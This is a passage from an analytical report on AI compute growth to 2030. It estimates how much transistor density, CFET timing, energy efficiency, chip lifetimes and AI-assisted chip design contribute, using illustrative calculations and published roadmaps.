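The share of growth that forecasters attribute to better chips also depends on whether they measure compute per chip, per unit of chip area, per dollar or per joule. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold. This attributes half of the growth to better chips, a larger share than Dean does, partly because a chip that doubles in size counts as a faster chip. Compute per area matters most when wafers are scarce, compute per dollar when money is scarce, and compute per joule when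 power is scarce.

### How much density adds by 2030

A simple calculation can separate the effect of density from everything else. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the forecasts above. It assumes that:

- compute sold per year grows 2.5-fold a year for four years, from 2026 to 2030;
- the density of AI chips rises 10% a year, in line with imec's roadmap;
- each transistor does as much work as before;
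- wafers, spending and chip design would develop in the same way without the density gain.

Compute sold would then grow 39-fold in four years (2.5⁴), with density contributing a factor of 1.5 (1.1⁴). Density would account for 0.55 of the 5.3 doublings, or about a tenth. Without density improvements, compute sold would grow 27-fold by 2030 and reach 39-fold growth five to six months later.

| Total growth per year | Growth in four years | Growth without density gains | Density's share of the doublings | Delay without density gains |
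|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 39-fold | 27-fold | 10% | 5–6 months |
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 11-fold | 14% | 8 months |
| 1.5-fold | 5.1-fold | 3.5-fold | 24% | 15 months |

Density matters more when everything else grows slowly. The last row is a realistic possibility, since Lee and Greenbaum's spending path implies growth of 1.5 to 1.7-fold. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts that AI data centres will triple their electricity use by 2030, or about 25% a year over five years. With the usual efficiency gains, compute would grow by a similar 1.6 to 1.7-fold a year.

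The result also depends on how fast transistor density grows. Nvidia roughly doubled the density of its chips between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, a gain of about 20% a year. If it repeated that by 2030, density would supply a fifth of the doublings at 2.5-fold annual growth, and losing that gain would cause a delay of about a year. The published roadmaps make a repeat unlikely. Rubin has about 210 million transistors per square millimetre, and Epoch AI's estimate for Feynman in 2028 works out at about 250 million per layer, a gain of roughly 9% a year.

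The calculation may also overstate how much density contributes while memory is scarce. Nvidia has reportedly decided to put less memory in Rubin Ultra, which would increase the number of chips in 2027 more than a 10% gain in logic density would.

### CFETs in 2031 or in 2034

IBM's most optimistic date for NanoStack is mid-2031, while one of imec's charts puts A7 in 2034. With either date, no AI chip with stacked transistors (CFETs) would be on sale by 2030. Most of the forecasts above end by then, so the choice of date doesn't affect them. Only the last year of the longer forecasts could include any CFETs.

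The three-year gap would matter after 2030. Suppose that CFETs let each wafer provide 1.5 times as much compute and that every AI chip switched to them at once. Yearly sales of compute from 2031 to 2034 would then be a third lower with the later date than with the earlier one. If other improvements were still raising sales 2.5-fold a year, they would make up the difference in about five months. At 1.5-fold growth, they would take a year.

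A real transition would be slower and have a much smaller early effect. If a tenth of new AI chips used CFETs in the first year, a 1.5-fold gain in those chips would raise the total compute sold by 5%. The gain may also be less than 1.5-fold, since imec's dimensions make A7, the first CFET node, only 1.2 times as dense as A10.

### When energy or investment matters more than density

For a data centre that can't get more electricity, energy efficiency is a better measure of a new node than density. A14 would allow 1.33 to 1.43 times as much computing as N2 from the same supply. Over the three years between the nodes, that is a gain of 10 to 13% a year, compared with about 6% from density. If the IEA is right about electricity, the energy savings from new nodes could account for about a fifth of the growth in compute.

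Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI got about a third more compute from each watt every year between 2023 and 2025. New process nodes account for only part of this gain, because better chip design also contributed.

Another objection is that density affects how much companies invest. The calculation above assumes that spending would stay the same without density gains, but slower progress would make compute more expensive than it would otherwise be. If compute per dollar rose 20% a year instead of 32%, spending would have to more than double every year, instead of rising 89%, to sustain 2.5-fold annual growth in compute. By the fourth year, the same compute would cost 46% more than if the 32% rate had continued, and companies might buy less of it.

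Expected progress can also discourage buyers, since a much better chip next year reduces the value of one bought today. Lee and Greenbaum call the useful life of AI chips the most influential assumption in their estimate. In their example, a $50,000 processor costs $10,000 a year if it lasts five years, but almost $17,000 a year if better chips make it uneconomic after three. Slower progress would let companies keep their chips longer and spend less on replacing them.

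Old chips have held their value well so far. Lee and Greenbaum report that rental prices for Nvidia's A100 and H100 suggest useful lives of five to six years or more, although the current shortage may explain this. Data centres are ageing faster than expected, because some designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

The expected arrival date of CFETs could affect purchases before they exist, mainly by changing how long a processor would have to compete with them. A processor bought in 2029 and used for five years would compete with CFET chips for about three years if they arrived in 2031, but hardly at all if they arrived in 2034. The effect should still be small. If compute per dollar keeps rising 32% a year, buyers already expect new chips to offer four times as much compute per dollar after five years, and a 1.5-fold gain from stacking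 would be only part of that increase.

Foundries have to act on their expectations years before buyers do. TSMC's decision to use High-NA machines from 2030 already affects what it orders and builds. Spending on future nodes could take some engineers and equipment away from expanding current ones, but it gives the industry a chance to keep growing after 2030.

### Whether AI can bring the dates forward

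All of the dates so far assume that people develop chips at roughly the usual speed. Epoch AI names automated research as one way that AI progress could exceed its projections. Dean expected AI-designed chips to raise average efficiency in 2027 to 2.4 times that of the H100 instead of 2.2 times, a gain of 9% that comes mostly from chips specialised for running models. The AI Futures Project's newer model leaves out automated hardware research, although the group says that including it would make its forecast of a rapid takeoff earlier.

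AI has already made some design tasks much faster. At Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026, Bill Dally said that adapting the company's library of standard cells to a new process used to take eight people about ten months. NVCell, a program that learned the task by trial and error, now does it overnight on a single GPU. Dally said its cells match or beat human designs on size, power and delay. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects AI to cut the time it takes to design a whole chip from about 18 months to weeks.

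If Jeff Dean is right about faster chip design, chips could improve noticeably before 2030 without a new manufacturing process. Designers could respond to new AI models within months and afford to make chips for narrower uses. Both would raise the number of useful operations per transistor. Factories would still need about 16 weeks from making the logic dies to shipping the finished chip, and engineers would still have to test the first samples. Faster design also would not increase the supply of wafers or memory.

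Developing a new process involves much more physical work. Engineers have to etch and coat real wafers, wait for the results, test whether transistors survive years of use, and order machines that may take a long time to arrive. AI can suggest better experiments and help write the 3D design software that CFETs need, but it can't skip these steps. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month. Those researchers run their experiments on computers, so their rapid adoption of AI is weak evidence of how quickly chipmakers can learn to make a new transistor.

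The published dates for new nodes do not yet show a general acceleration. Intel has brought 14A forward by a year, but imec's latest roadmap puts A2 five years later than its 2022 roadmap did. The interval between nodes has not shortened, although AI tools have improved enormously.

Even a large acceleration in chip research would have little effect on AI compute before 2030. IBM's earliest date for NanoStack is five years after June 2026. If AI halved the research time but building and equipping a factory still took 18 months, the total would fall from 60 months to 39, and production would start in September 2029. If output then grew as quickly as N2's did, NanoStack would account for about 8% of a large foundry's wafer revenue by the second quarter of 2030. Its share of AI compute would probably be lower, since the first products are unlikely to be large AI processors.
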